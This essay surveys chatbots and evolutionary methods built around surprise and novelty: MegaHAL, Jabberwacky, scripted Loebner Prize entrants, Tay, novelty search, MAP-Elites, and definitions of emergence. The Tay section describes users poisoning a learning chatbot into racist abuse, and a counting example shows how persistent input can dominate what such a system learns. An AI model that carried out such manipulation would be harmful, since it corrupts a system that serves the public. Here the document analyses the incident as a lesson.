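In one conversation, a user typed that Roentgen discovered the X-rays and then asked who had discovered them. MegaHAL answered correctly, which required no knowledge of physics. Starting from "discovered", the forward model can supply "the X-rays" and the backward model can supply "Roentgen". The user also typed that Roentgen had won the Nobel Prize for physics in 1900. MegaHAL repeated this too, although the first Nobel Prizes were awarded in 1901.

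MegaHAL can generate many hundreds of candidates per second, but it displays only one. To choose, it calculates how much information the keywords carry. Hutchens and Alder define the information of a word *w* after a sequence of symbols *s* as

```
I(w|s) = -log2 P(w|s)
```

where P(w|s) is the probability that the model gives to *w* at that point. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. Suppose the user has mentioned a cat, and the program has two candidates. In the first, "cat" comes after words that it follows one time in four, so it has a probability of 1/4 and carries 2 bits. In the second, it turns up where the model gives it a probability of only 1/64, so it carries 6 bits. MegaHAL displays the second.

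The published description doesn't explain how to score a reply that contains several keywords. Docs.rs' *megahal_gen*, a later version of the program in another language, follows the original code closely and includes the missing details. It adds up the information of every keyword in the reply, once with the forward model and once with the backward one, averaging the probabilities from contexts of different lengths for each keyword. It uses natural logarithms instead of base 2, which changes the size of the scores but not the ranking of the replies. It also rejects any candidate identical to what the user typed, since otherwise the program might repeat the user's words.

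Adding up the scores favours replies with more keywords, so the code applies a penalty. The program counts each keyword twice, once per model, and when the count reaches eight, it divides the total score by the square root of one less than the count. If every keyword scores 6 bits under each model, a reply with three keywords scores 36 bits. A reply with four would score 48, but dividing by the square root of seven reduces that to about 18. A heavier penalty starts at a count of sixteen. The program therefore usually picks a sentence in which a few of the user's words appear in unexpected places.

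MegaHAL uses its own language model to calculate how surprising a reply is. It doesn't estimate what would surprise the user, which can easily be different. Its training text included film scripts, and a user named Forrest was incensed when it quoted *Forrest Gump* at him. Hutchens and Alder write that choosing the most surprising reply "helps to guarantee its originality". Delacroix would object that surprise doesn't guarantee originality. Choosing surprising replies does make the program less likely to give the obvious answer, which was a practical advantage in a contest where repetition revealed which contestants were programs.

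### Why a surprising reply also has to make sense

If replies were judged only by how surprising they were, a random string of words would be the best reply. Hutchens addresses this problem in "Conversation Simulation and Sensible Surprises", a chapter of *Parsing the Turing Test*, edited by Epstein, Roberts and Beber (2009). He asks readers to guess each word of a sentence as they read it, then ends the sentence with "sausage", a word that carries a lot of information in Shannon's sense but is useless to the reader.

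Hutchens argued that people see intelligence in "surprising yet sensible behaviour". They soon dismiss a predictable program as a mechanism, but the more an erratic program's reply surprises them, the more relevant it has to seem in hindsight. MegaHAL's sentences were consistently surprising but seldom sensible, so he added the keywords to give them some relevance. For example, when a user explained that Augustine was a Christian philosopher around the year 400, MegaHAL replied "I did not run that year". The reply sounds like a joke because it shares a single word with the user's sentence.

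Hutchens estimated that about one reply in ten was eerily good. He reported that people talked to MegaHAL for hours in the hope of another good one, and compared this to intermittent reinforcement, the irregular rewards that keep an animal pressing a lever. He did not take the good replies as evidence of intelligence. The program produced gibberish most of the time, and people remembered the occasions when chance made it appropriate. One user expected it to grow into a person of average intellect, by the law of averages. Surprising replies are weak evidence of intelligence here, because the program chose replies for surprise and users remembered the ones that surprised them.

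Hutchens chose MegaHAL's initial training text, which included handwritten sentences giving it a false name, age and occupation, but he had little control over what its hundreds of daily users taught it. They taught it to respond in French, Greek, Japanese and Hebrew, among other languages. Most typed in rude words to see what would happen. A clergyman spent hours teaching it about the love of Jesus and got blasphemous replies. One man was annoyed at how much it had learned about his personal life. Hutchens reported all this with evident amusement and thought that people's reactions might reveal more about them than about the program. A later version has a command that stops it from learning from users.

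His next project was at Artificial Intelligence Ltd., where he became chief scientist in 2000. The company was trying to build the child machine that Turing had proposed. Its program, HAL, started without even the assumption that spaces separate words, and learned from trainers rather than strangers. The trainers rewarded good output and corrected or deleted bad output, and the company deliberately kept them from knowing how the program worked. A psycholinguist who read one transcript without knowing its source took HAL for a normal 15-month-old.

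### Jabberwacky's borrowed sentences

Rollo Carpenter's Jabberwacky relied on its users even more than MegaHAL did. According to the program's website, quoted in Rettberg's *Jabberwacky* (2004), it "stores everything everyone has ever said" and finds the most appropriate reply by matching patterns in the context. It had no hard-coded rules for conversation and used only what it had learned. Jabberwacky mainly looked for an old sentence that fitted, whereas MegaHAL built new ones a word at a time.

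The Register (2006) printed an odd exchange between a judge and Joan, a character based on Jabberwacky. Joan correctly said that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. When the judge asked whether there could be more, Joan replied that this was unlikely, then added, "You can change your opinion, but not your constitution." The judge objected that this was a matter of physics and maths, and Joan replied that a five-ounce bird could not carry a one-pound coconut, a line from *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*.

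Carpenter had not written that joke for that moment and probably could not have predicted it, but the humor came from people. Jabberwacky was original, if at all, in moving a remark from one conversation to another. Rettberg, who was teaching a university class on writing and the internet, found the idea of a "collectively authored bot" very compelling. But he thought the similarly named Jabberwock, a scripted bot that won the 2003 Loebner Prize, seemed more human. His students generally agreed, because Jabberwock was better at stammering, changing the subject and otherwise hiding what it couldn't do.

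### Programs that left little to chance

Many of the most successful Loebner entrants did not want their programs to surprise them, because a single reply that no person would give could reveal the program to a judge. Hutchens had himself won in 1996 with a scripted program called HeX, which he built in under a month, partly to demonstrate that the contest was not advancing the field. In *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens 1997), he explains that he studied transcripts of earlier contests and found that word-for-word repetition was the biggest giveaway. He gave HeX an opinionated character based on himself and hundreds of templates for changing the subject.

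HeX used MegaHAL only as a backup. The program first looked for a suitable prewritten reply, then for a witty answer to a known trick question. If both failed, it generated a reply with MegaHAL and used it only if it met certain criteria, such as containing at least two keywords. Hutchens also entered an early MegaHAL on its own that year, "as a bit of fun", and fully expected it to come last.

Thomas Whalen, who won the 1994 contest, tried to control the judge's side of the conversation too. For the 1995 contest, he invented a cleaner who was about to lose his job over a stolen radio. The cleaner read no books or newspapers, and he worked nights, so he had an excuse for not knowing what was on television. Whalen hoped the judges would ask about the radio, since he had prepared answers about it. When they asked about other things, the program could often only reply "Huh?" In a chapter in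 the same volume as Hutchens's, Whalen argues that linking prewritten answers to the questions people actually ask has been more successful in these contests than more ambitious linguistic methods.

Wilcox and Wilcox (2013), in *Making it Real*, describe perhaps the most thorough scripting. Their programs came first twice and second once in three years of competition. They write that the illusion of understanding "isn't by accident". For a character called Angela, they wrote a 25-page biography covering her family, jobs and tastes, and turned it into rules. A "control topic" decided which set of rules to try next. They also planned the order of questions and statements. Angela usually asked for the user's opinion before giving her own, because users who heard hers first tended to reply with theirs before she had asked, when the script wasn't ready for it.

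Scripted programs did not always win, as Carpenter's learning characters, George and Joan, took the prize in 2005 and 2006. The contest was also a poor test of the value of surprise, because a judge with a few minutes to unmask a machine wants something different from a person who comes back every evening to see what it will do. The results do show that surprise was one of several aims among chatbot developers, and that those who wanted their programs to pass for human often had good reason to avoid it.

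Weil's own chatbot, MrMind, which she ran from 1998 to 2014, combined the two attitudes. It asked visitors to convince it that they were human. It learned nothing by itself. Weil wrote everything it said and revised the script by hand after reading the transcripts. She wanted the visitors to surprise her, and they did. One claimed to be human "because I jump over puddles", and another claimed to understand "how people can be like rain". She knew MrMind would have no sensible answer to most such claims, so she gave it stock replies to keep the conversation going.

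### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with the public on Twitter. According to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, Tay was meant to imitate the conversational style of a 19-year-old woman and used people's responses to refine its model of conversation. Microsoft promoted this learning on its website with the line "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

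Within 24 hours, users had turned Tay into a source of racist, sexist and xenophobic abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. Some of the abuse didn't require learning, because people discovered that Tay would repeat text on request. That Friday, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Lee wrote that Tay would return only when the company was confident it could "better anticipate malicious intent" that conflicted with Microsoft's principles.

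A simple counting model shows how a few people can have so much influence. Suppose a program's data contains a phrase four times, always with a harmless continuation. If a handful of users then type the phrase 36 times with an insult at the end, the probability that the program follows it with the insult rises from zero to 36 in 40, or 90 per cent. Tay was surely more complicated, but any system that gives people influence in proportion to how much they type will give most of it to the most persistent users, unless somebody filters what they send.

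Microsoft had released the chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014, and millions of young people there exchanged messages with it, according to press coverage quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*. Many confided in it about heartbreak or a lost job. Microsoft's experience with these users had not prepared it for people who would exploit a chatbot's ability to learn.

MegaHAL's visitors had behaved in much the same way almost twenty years earlier, and Hutchens had found it funny. The difference was largely where the replies went. People taught MegaHAL obscenities on a university web page that described the program as weird. Tay posted in public under the name of one of the world's largest companies, and its insults could reach people who had never chosen to talk to it. Microsoft was able to switch Tay off within a day, but could not foresee what it would post while it was running.

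Tay became a standard warning about letting chatbots learn from the public. Harvard's account describes it as a lesson in the quality of training data, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, reproduces Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), among its incident reports. Developers can still train models on conversations with strangers if they collect and filter the conversations first. Tay learned during its conversations, which left little time to check what people were teaching it.

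## Novelty search: removing the objective from evolutionary computation

In 2008 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists at the University of Central Florida, introduced novelty search, an evolutionary method that breeds from the candidates that behave least like those already tried. Hutchens had done something similar to make MegaHAL's conversation livelier. His program generated hundreds of sentences and displayed the one whose keywords were least probable under its own model. Lehman and Stanley wanted to use novelty to solve problems. They thought some problems become easier when the program stops selecting for progress towards the solution.

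### How a fitness function leads to a dead end

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm, like the one that looked for the shortest route, breeds from the candidates with the highest fitness scores. This works when a series of small improvements in the score leads all the way to the solution. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that difficult problems often have no such series.

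Their main example is a simulated robot in a maze. An obvious fitness function is

```
f = b - d
```

where d is the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal, and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. They set b to 300. Suppose one robot drives into a dead end and stops 20 units from the goal, with a wall in between. Another sets off along the correct route, which at first leads away from the goal, and runs out of time 120 units away. The first scores 280 and the second 180, so the program breeds from the first. Its offspring can hardly improve, because a small change that takes them out of the dead end also lowers their score. After some generations most of the population is stuck at the wall.

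Such a dead end is called a local optimum. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when selection by fitness is unlikely to escape its local optima in a reasonable time. They compare such a problem to a Chinese finger trap, which you escape by pushing your fingers further in. The intermediate forms that lead to a solution are its stepping stones, and a fitness function may give them low scores. Programmers already had remedies, such as keeping the population varied or setting a series of easier tasks first. But a varied population is still selected by the same misleading score, and somebody has to know the stepping stones in advance to design the easier tasks.

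### Scoring difference instead of progress

In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) replaced the fitness score with a novelty score and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The experimenter first chooses a behaviour description, a short list of numbers that summarises what a candidate did. For the maze, they used the two coordinates of the robot's final position, so robots that stop in the same corner count as behaving alike even if their controllers are quite different.

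The program also keeps an archive of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared. It scores each new candidate by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population:

```
novelty(x) = (d1 + d2 + ... + dk) / k
```

where d1 is the distance from x to its nearest neighbour, d2 the distance to the next nearest, and so on.

Suppose a behaviour is a single number, earlier candidates behaved at 1, 2 and 9, and k is 2. A new candidate at 3 is 1 away from its nearest neighbour and 2 away from the next, so it scores 1.5. A candidate at 6 is 3 away from 9 and 4 away from 2, so it scores 3.5, and the program is more likely to breed from it. If that behaviour then enters the archive, a second candidate at 6 has neighbours at distances 0 and 3 and scores only 1.5. The population therefore has to keep producing new behaviours to score well.

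In the maze experiments, k was 15. A behaviour entered the archive if its novelty score passed a threshold. The program lowered the threshold when no behaviour had entered for 2,500 evaluations and raised it when more than four had entered in that time. It also added one candidate in a thousand at random.

Lehman and Stanley gave two reasons why novelty search need not go on finding useless novelties for ever. First, walls and physics limit what a robot can do, so there are far fewer distinct behaviours than possible controllers. Second, they evolved the controllers with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with very small neural networks and gradually adds nodes and connections, so simple behaviours tend to come first. Once robots have crashed in all the easy places, a robot can get a high novelty score only by steering round a wall.

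### The maze experiments

Each robot had six sensors for the distance to obstacles, four that indicated the direction of the goal, and controls for turning and driving. It had 400 time steps to move. Lehman and Stanley drew a medium maze and a harder one, in which the correct route runs through areas much further from the goal than the dead ends are. They ran each method 40 times on each maze, for up to 250,000 evaluations a run. A robot solved the maze if it finished within five units of the goal. In further runs, they gave the robots random scores to check whether novelty search merely amounted to random selection. Later they removed two outer walls from the hard maze and ran both main methods 100 times.

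| Maze | Novelty | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not run |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, while fitness-based search needed 56,334. On the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random. Since the two main methods differed only in how they scored robots, and both scores used only the robot's final position, these results are good evidence that the fitness function caused the failures. They don't show how common such problems are, because Lehman and Stanley had designed the maze to be deceptive.

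Lehman and Stanley also tried a harder problem, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, the controllers from novelty search travelled an average of 4.04 metres in 15 simulated seconds, against 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. The best controller from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness-based search travelled 6.8. Early walkers all fall over, so a fitness function that rewards distance favours those that fall the furthest. Novelty search keeps different ways of falling, including some with a useful swing of the legs. The comparison is less clean than in the maze, because the behaviour description recorded the robot's position every second while the fitness function used only the total distance. Lehman and Stanley justified this by arguing that adding the extra information to the fitness function would have favoured a particular style of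 walking.

### When novelty search fails

With two outer walls gone, a robot could drive into the empty space outside the maze and earn a high score by stopping somewhere new, without having learned anything about getting round walls. Novelty search still did slightly better than fitness-based search, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Novelty search can succeed even in a large behaviour space. Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times during a run, which gave a description with 400 numbers instead of two. Novelty search still solved the enclosed hard maze consistently, with no significant loss of performance. They suggested that this was because chaotic paths need large networks, which NEAT reaches late. The walls also still confined every path. Success seems to depend on how many easy novelties there are from which the robot learns nothing, and the number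 of coordinates is only a rough guide to that.

Experiments with groups of simulated robots fit this explanation. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) reports that, in a task involving a charging station, novelty search with a simple behaviour description found solutions as good as the best from fitness-based search, and a wider variety of them.

Performance dropped with a larger description of four loosely related features. The programs tried many combinations of energy, movement and distance from the station, but explored the number of surviving robots least. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) also warns about features unrelated to the task.

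The score can also become unreliable. *BR-NS* (2021) points out that when a description has very many dimensions, a candidate's nearest and furthest neighbours are often almost equally far away, so the average distance to the nearest ones carries little information.

A description can also do harm by leaving out too much. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots equally far from the goal but on opposite sides of it looked identical, so once the search had found a dead end, a useful position at the same distance could fail to count as novel.

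### Picbreeder

The idea for novelty search came from Picbreeder, a website that Stanley and his students opened to the public in 2007. It works much like Dawkins's biomorphs, with the user choosing from 15 images at a time. Each image comes from a small network of mathematical functions that calculates the brightness of every point from its position, and NEAT mutates the network. Users can publish an image for others to continue breeding from.

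That year Stanley was playing with the site when an image of an alien turned into a race car, according to an article republished by SPE, a petroleum engineers' society. The people who bred the alien did not have to be aiming for a car. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) reported in *Picbreeder* that users had published more than 7,500 images by August 2010. Published images took an average of 151 generations to breed, though a single session lasted only about 20 generations.

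Most top-rated images did not have top-rated parents, which supports keeping unpopular images in case they lead to popular ones. But top-rated images had on average four times as many top-rated children as images in general, so popularity was a useful guide to which images to breed from, even though it missed many of the parents of top-rated images.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) then used six Picbreeder images as targets. They kept the same software but replaced the human user with a fitness function that compared each candidate with the target, point by point. They ran the program 20 times for each image, with ten times Picbreeder's population and up to 30,000 generations per run. It matched the two simplest images in 14 and 11 of the 20 runs and an eye in one, but it never matched the other three, including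 a skull that Picbreeder users had reached in 74 generations. When the program succeeded, its networks were much larger than those that produced the original images.

Woolley and Stanley concluded that the objective was the problem, because the skull's ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and any measure of resemblance to the skull would reject them. That explains well why matching failed, but the experiment also removed the person when it added the target. A person can notice that a picture is symmetrical or looks vaguely like a face, which the fitness function couldn't detect.

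The experiment also has no comparison group to test whether a search that wasn't aimed at the six images would reach them. Such a group would probably have missed the skull as well, and Woolley and Stanley call it virtually impossible for a person to breed the skull again from scratch. They reply that Picbreeder should get credit for producing interesting images in general. That seems fair, but such a system helps only people who don't much mind which image they get. The maze result is stronger because novelty search reached a goal that the experimenters had chosen beforehand.

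### From mazes to society

By 2014 Stanley was drawing much wider conclusions. In slides for a workshop on innovation, Stanley argued that we should want others to follow paths we think are wrong, because those people may lay the stepping stones for our greatest discoveries. One slide then reads, "Wait, these implications are not about computer science!"

Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), developed this into a general case against ambitious objectives. They argue that the stepping stones to a major achievement rarely resemble it, so people who judge each step by its resemblance to the goal will discard the steps they need. Their favourite example, quoted in FoAM's reading notes on the book, is that the first computers used vacuum tubes, but nobody developed them in order to build a computer. Stanley and Lehman recommend collecting novel and interesting things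 without asking where they lead. They make an exception for modest objectives, which are only a stepping stone away. UCF, their university, announced the book as a challenge to the way institutions run education, science funding and medical research.

Lehman and Stanley had been more careful in their 2011 paper, where they wrote that they would be remiss if readers concluded that novelty search is "better" than search with an objective. The later Picbreeder results do not remove the need for that caution.

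In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a 2015 review of Stanley and Lehman's book, the theoretical biologist Harold de Vladar describes trying to breed a flower on Picbreeder. He refused to let other images distract him and gave up after more than 200 clicks, which he took as a good illustration of the book's main point. But he found the ideas largely one-sided and thought Stanley and Lehman had stretched a very simple model to cover big social issues. He also noted that their thesis is hard to dispute, because one can find stepping stones behind any success. He still believed they were largely right.

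The moon landings look like a counterexample to the book's thesis, because people planned and achieved an ambitious objective. In *Review Essay* (2026), kingcnut answers that by the 1960s engineers could break much of the task into known kinds of problem, which nobody could have done in 1865. This gives a usable test of when to plan, which is whether people can already name most of the steps. It also makes the book's thesis much narrower, since even an enormously ambitious goal can pass the test.

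A commenter on *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, on the forum LessWrong, objected that A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, solves mazes efficiently while pursuing the goal. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment, because Lehman and Stanley were evolving a controller that could drive through the maze by itself, and they say explicitly that the task is not pathfinding. It has more force against the book, because the maze's fitness function, a distance score, was a very short-sighted way to pursue an objective. A dog that sees food behind a transparent fence will generally walk away from the food to get around the fence, while still wanting it. Scientists and funders can plan detours too, so the failure of a distance score doesn't show that they would do better without a goal.

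The history of vacuum tubes also supports the book less than it first appears to. Engineers used early tubes to detect radio signals, so they had an objective, though it was not to build a computer. Woolley and Stanley similarly concede that Picbreeder users sometimes had aims of their own, even though the site as a whole had none. Both cases support letting many people pursue different goals and keeping what they find, which is a sensible policy for a research funder but still relies on objectives.

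### What the experimenter still controls

Experimenters keep more control in novelty search than its slogan suggests, because they choose how to describe behaviour. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that the resulting exploration, and any reward it leads to, therefore depend on the experimenter's beliefs. Lehman and Stanley described robots by their final position because the goal in the maze was to reach a particular place. If they had described robots by how often they turned, the program could have collected robots that just spun on the spot in different ways.

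Lehman and Stanley also wrote the simulator, including its walls and time limit, and gave every robot sensors that pointed towards the goal. The robots could therefore sense the goal, even though it played no part in selection. The program also used the goal to decide when to stop, by checking whether each robot had solved the maze. Without that check, the search could have continued indefinitely, producing robots that stopped in very slightly different places. Lehman and Stanley admit that a human observer would find this underwhelming.

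The search is undirected in that no goal decides which robots reproduce, and the experimenters could not predict which controllers would evolve. The robots had no way to act outside the simulation. Lehman and Stanley had given up the objective in order to reach it, and they closed the 2008 paper's discussion with the sentence "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them."

### Bringing performance back

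Novelty search is poor at refining the solutions it finds. Once a robot has reached the goal, the novelty score gives no advantage to a robot that gets there faster or more reliably. Lehman and Stanley suggested using novelty to find a rough solution and a fitness function to refine it, or selecting for novelty and fitness at once. They cite Jean-Baptiste Mouret, who tried such combinations on the same maze task in 2009. In his experiments, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but combining it with fitness produced more exact ones.

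Some researchers added back some direction because novelty search wandered. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains" and combines it with human selection and an objective. Lehman and Stanley began testing a minimal criterion that a candidate must meet before its novelty counts, much as an organism must survive long enough to reproduce.

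Quality-diversity methods use performance throughout the search, looking for many different solutions that are each good of their kind. In MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, the experimenter chooses a few features of behaviour, divides their possible values into a grid, and supplies a performance score. The program starts with random candidates and puts each into the cell that matches its behaviour. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell, mutates the candidate there and tests the offspring. The offspring is placed in its matching cell if that cell is empty or if it performs better than the candidate already there.

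Suppose the candidates are walking robots, sorted by how high they lift their feet and how long their strides are, with speed as the score. A slow robot with a high step survives as long as no faster robot has the same kind of gait. A fitness-based search would probably discard it in favour of a fast shuffler. One of its descendants may take longer strides, land in a different cell and be faster than the robot already there. The slow robot has then served as a stepping stone without anyone having to identify it as one.

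MAP-Elites therefore keeps the most useful feature of novelty search, that candidates don't all compete on a single scale. But the experimenter again defines what counts as better, and must also decide in advance which differences get a separate cell. Some later systems use a language model for part of that second decision, to judge whether a new task or design is interesting.

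## How emergence, surprise and open-endedness were defined and measured

Novelty search can reward differences that nobody cares about. Researchers who valued surprising systems needed a way to decide which surprises mattered. Four of their proposals, published between 1992 and 2024, use different criteria: the observer's reaction, the mathematics of the rules, the survival of what evolves, and the observer's ability to learn.

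### The emergence test

In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère complained that artificial-life researchers may report unexpected behavior in simulated creatures as "emergent" without looking for its cause, whereas a programmer would debug a bank's accounting program that behaved unexpectedly. They proposed a stricter test for using the label. They took the idea from the Turing test, which replaces a definition of intelligence with a judge's verdict.

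Their test has three conditions, which they called design, observation and surprise. The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in one language. An observer who fully understands the design uses a different language to describe what the whole system does. The observer is surprised because it is not obvious how the local interactions cause that behaviour.

Langton's ant passes the test of emergence based on surprise. The ant walks on a grid of black and white cells. When it lands on a white cell, it paints it black and turns right, and when it lands on a black cell, it paints it white and turns left. After thousands of moves it starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends in one direction for ever. The rules cover only colours and turns, and somebody who knows them would still not expect a highway.

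Luc Steels programmed a robot with two behaviours, one that sought walls and one that avoided obstacles, and together they made it follow walls. Steels considered the wall-following emergent because nothing in the robot sensed or controlled its distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues disagreed because anyone who knows about both behaviours can easily work out that the robot will travel alongside the wall.

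Ronald and colleagues were less sure about Reynolds's simulated birds. They wrote that flocking was a clear case of emergence in 1987, but that one could now say it no longer passed their test, because computer animators used the technique so widely that it had stopped surprising anyone. Emergence of this kind can therefore vanish without any change in the system, though it isn't clear that understanding is what makes it vanish. An animator who has used the program for ten years expects a flock and may have no idea why those rules produce one. Ronald and colleagues also wrote that the real question is how hard the observer finds it to connect the two descriptions. That suggests emergence should last until somebody can explain it, whereas their verdict on the birds relies on familiarity.

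On either reading, whether something is emergent depends on who is looking and when. That makes the test a poor measure of progress, because a field could find more emergence by using observers who understand less. Ronald and colleagues mention that experimenters could write down what they expect before they run the system. This partial safeguard would at least stop them from deciding afterwards that they had been surprised.

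*Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) later applied the test to neural networks that sort patterns, such as handwritten letters, into classes. An engineer can know every connection and weight in the network and still be unable to explain fully how it recognises a letter it has never seen. Ronald and Sipper called this lasting surprise "unsurprising surprise", because the engineer expects the network to work but does not know exactly how.

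In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, Ronald and Sipper describe an invented face scanner that recognises 98.5 per cent of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3 per cent at the entrance to city hall, where the lighting is different. The engineer can retrain the scanner on the spot but cannot say which of its weights are at fault. Ronald and Sipper recommend especially strict testing for any product containing emergent technology. They write that researchers who hope to create new forms of life, by contrast, want "surprising surprise", which takes the observer completely aback. In engineering, they note, this kind of surprise is almost always nasty.

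### Results that require running the system

In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau set the 1999 test aside because it relied on "the subjective basis of observer surprise". He had already published a definition that did not depend on anyone's reaction, in *Weak Emergence* (1997). Under that definition, a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means working through the system's steps one after another. The external conditions are the starting state and anything that later enters from outside, including chance events.

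His main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway devised. Each cell on a grid has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a living cell stays alive only if two or three of them are.

Some patterns can be predicted with a short proof instead of a simulation. In a square block of four living cells, each has three living neighbours, so all four survive. No dead cell beside the block has more than two living neighbours, so none comes alive. The block therefore never changes.

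The R pentomino has only one more living cell. Its first step looks like this, with # for a living cell:

```
step 0      step 1
 .##         ###
 ##.         #..
 .#.         ##.
```

The centre cell has four living neighbours and dies, and two cells on the left come alive. The pattern then spreads irregularly and throws off gliders, groups of five cells that travel diagonally across the grid. Some patterns in the Game of Life grow for ever, and as far as Bedau knew, running this one was the only way to find out whether it would. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

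The result remains weakly emergent even after a reader has learned it from the previous sentence. Bedau's definition depends on which derivations exist, not on who has found them or remembers the answer. Even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps. A result therefore stays weakly emergent however familiar it becomes, whereas flocking became less emergent with familiarity under the 1999 test.

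It doesn't require surprise either, as one of Bedau's experiments illustrates. In a model by the physicist Norman Packard, simulated agents look for food using strategies coded in their genes. Bedau and a collaborator added a gene that set each agent's mutation rate. A population needs enough mutation to try new strategies, but too much destroys the good ones it already has. They therefore expected selection to push the rate to roughly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and it did. At step 333,333 of one run, they scrambled every agent's strategy genes. The average mutation rate rose sharply while the population learned to find food again, then came back down.

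Bedau counts these changes as weakly emergent because their details can be learned only by simulation, though he had a good idea beforehand of what would happen. A designer who can't derive the course of a run may still know roughly where it will end up, and can often adjust the system on that basis. Bedau also notes that most random starting patterns in the Game of Life soon produce a glider. Someone who has watched many of them can predict how often this happens, but not whether a particular pattern will do it.

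The definition is hard to apply with certainty because it requires that no shortcut exists. Bedau admits that he knows of no proof of this for the R pentomino, and relies on nobody having found a shortcut. Someone who had only run Rule 30 might have thought the white triangles along its edge met the definition too, until someone found an exact law for their sizes. Simulation is also not quite enough in Bedau's own example. Running the R pentomino to step 1,103 shows what is on the grid at that step. Concluding that it will never grow again also requires an argument, as with the block, that the remaining pieces only repeat themselves and that the gliders will not hit anything.

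Critics could also object that too much counts as weakly emergent. Bedau grants that a knife's ability to slice bread may be weakly emergent from its molecules, and that countless arbitrary facts about the Game of Life probably are too. He replies that weak emergence is the norm in complex systems and that the scientist's job is to find the interesting cases. This defence is reasonable, but it means that researchers cannot claim success merely because they had to run a program to find out what it would do.

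### Counting what survives

In *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, Bedau and Packard (1992) proposed a way to tell from the outside whether a system is evolving. Their method assumes that useful inventions tend to stay in a population. The researcher first decides what to treat as a component, such as a genotype (a particular set of genes). Each component has a counter that goes up for as long as the component is present, and the counter's value is the component's evolutionary activity.

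A component can also last a long time through luck. To allow for this, the researcher runs a neutral comparison, or "shadow", in which the program chooses at random which individuals reproduce and die. Components still come and go in the shadow, but being well adapted doesn't help them.

Suppose that at step 1,000 a real run contains four genotypes, which have been present for 800, 500, 290 and 10 steps. Its diversity is 4, its total activity is 1,600 and its mean activity is 400. The shadow also contains four genotypes, with counts of 60, 40, 15 and 5, so its mean activity is 30. If nothing in the shadow lasts beyond 100 steps, the researcher can use 100 as a threshold that a genotype is unlikely to reach by chance. Three of the real genotypes have passed it. Another statistic, new activity, covers only the components that have just crossed the threshold, so it falls to zero when all the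 components above the threshold crossed it long ago.

Bedau, Snyder and Packard used these statistics in 1998 to sort long-term evolution into three classes, by whether adaptive activity was absent, bounded or unbounded. In the unbounded class, new components keep crossing the threshold and total activity keeps growing. They examined the fossil record of roughly the last 540 million years and Echo, John Holland's model in which simple creatures compete for resources. They found unbounded growth in the fossil record but not in Echo, and suspected that no existing artificial system showed it. They considered building a system that did to be among the field's highest priorities.

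In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Standish applied the statistics to Ecolab, a mathematical model of an evolving ecology, and found that Ecolab's class depended on the mutation rate. There was no activity without mutation, and adaptations could not last when the rate was too high. Channon later reported that his own system had passed the test, which only families of organisms in the fossil record had passed before.

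Such a pass is not conclusive, because every run is finite and a curve that is still rising when the experimenter stops may level off later. The same is true of the fossil record. The comparison with life is also uneven. In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, Bedau, Snyder and colleagues made neutral versions of their artificial models, but nobody can rerun the history of life with random deaths. Palaeontologists also count families, each of which may contain many species, while a programmer may count individual genotypes, and this choice can affect the result.

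An advantage of the statistics is that they don't require anyone to be surprised, since a new genotype that persists adds to the total even if nobody looks at it. But a genotype that persists because it copies itself slightly faster can add just as much as one that produces an entirely new way of living. Persistence is good evidence that a genotype is useful to the organism, but much weaker evidence that a person would want to know about it.

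### Novel and learnable

In 2024, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a mathematical definition of open-endedness that again depends on an observer. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* calls a system open-ended to an observer if the artefacts it produces are both novel and learnable. The definition formalises a remark by the researcher Lisa Soros that an open-ended system leaves its observers "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect". Hutchens had wanted MegaHAL's replies to have much the same effect.

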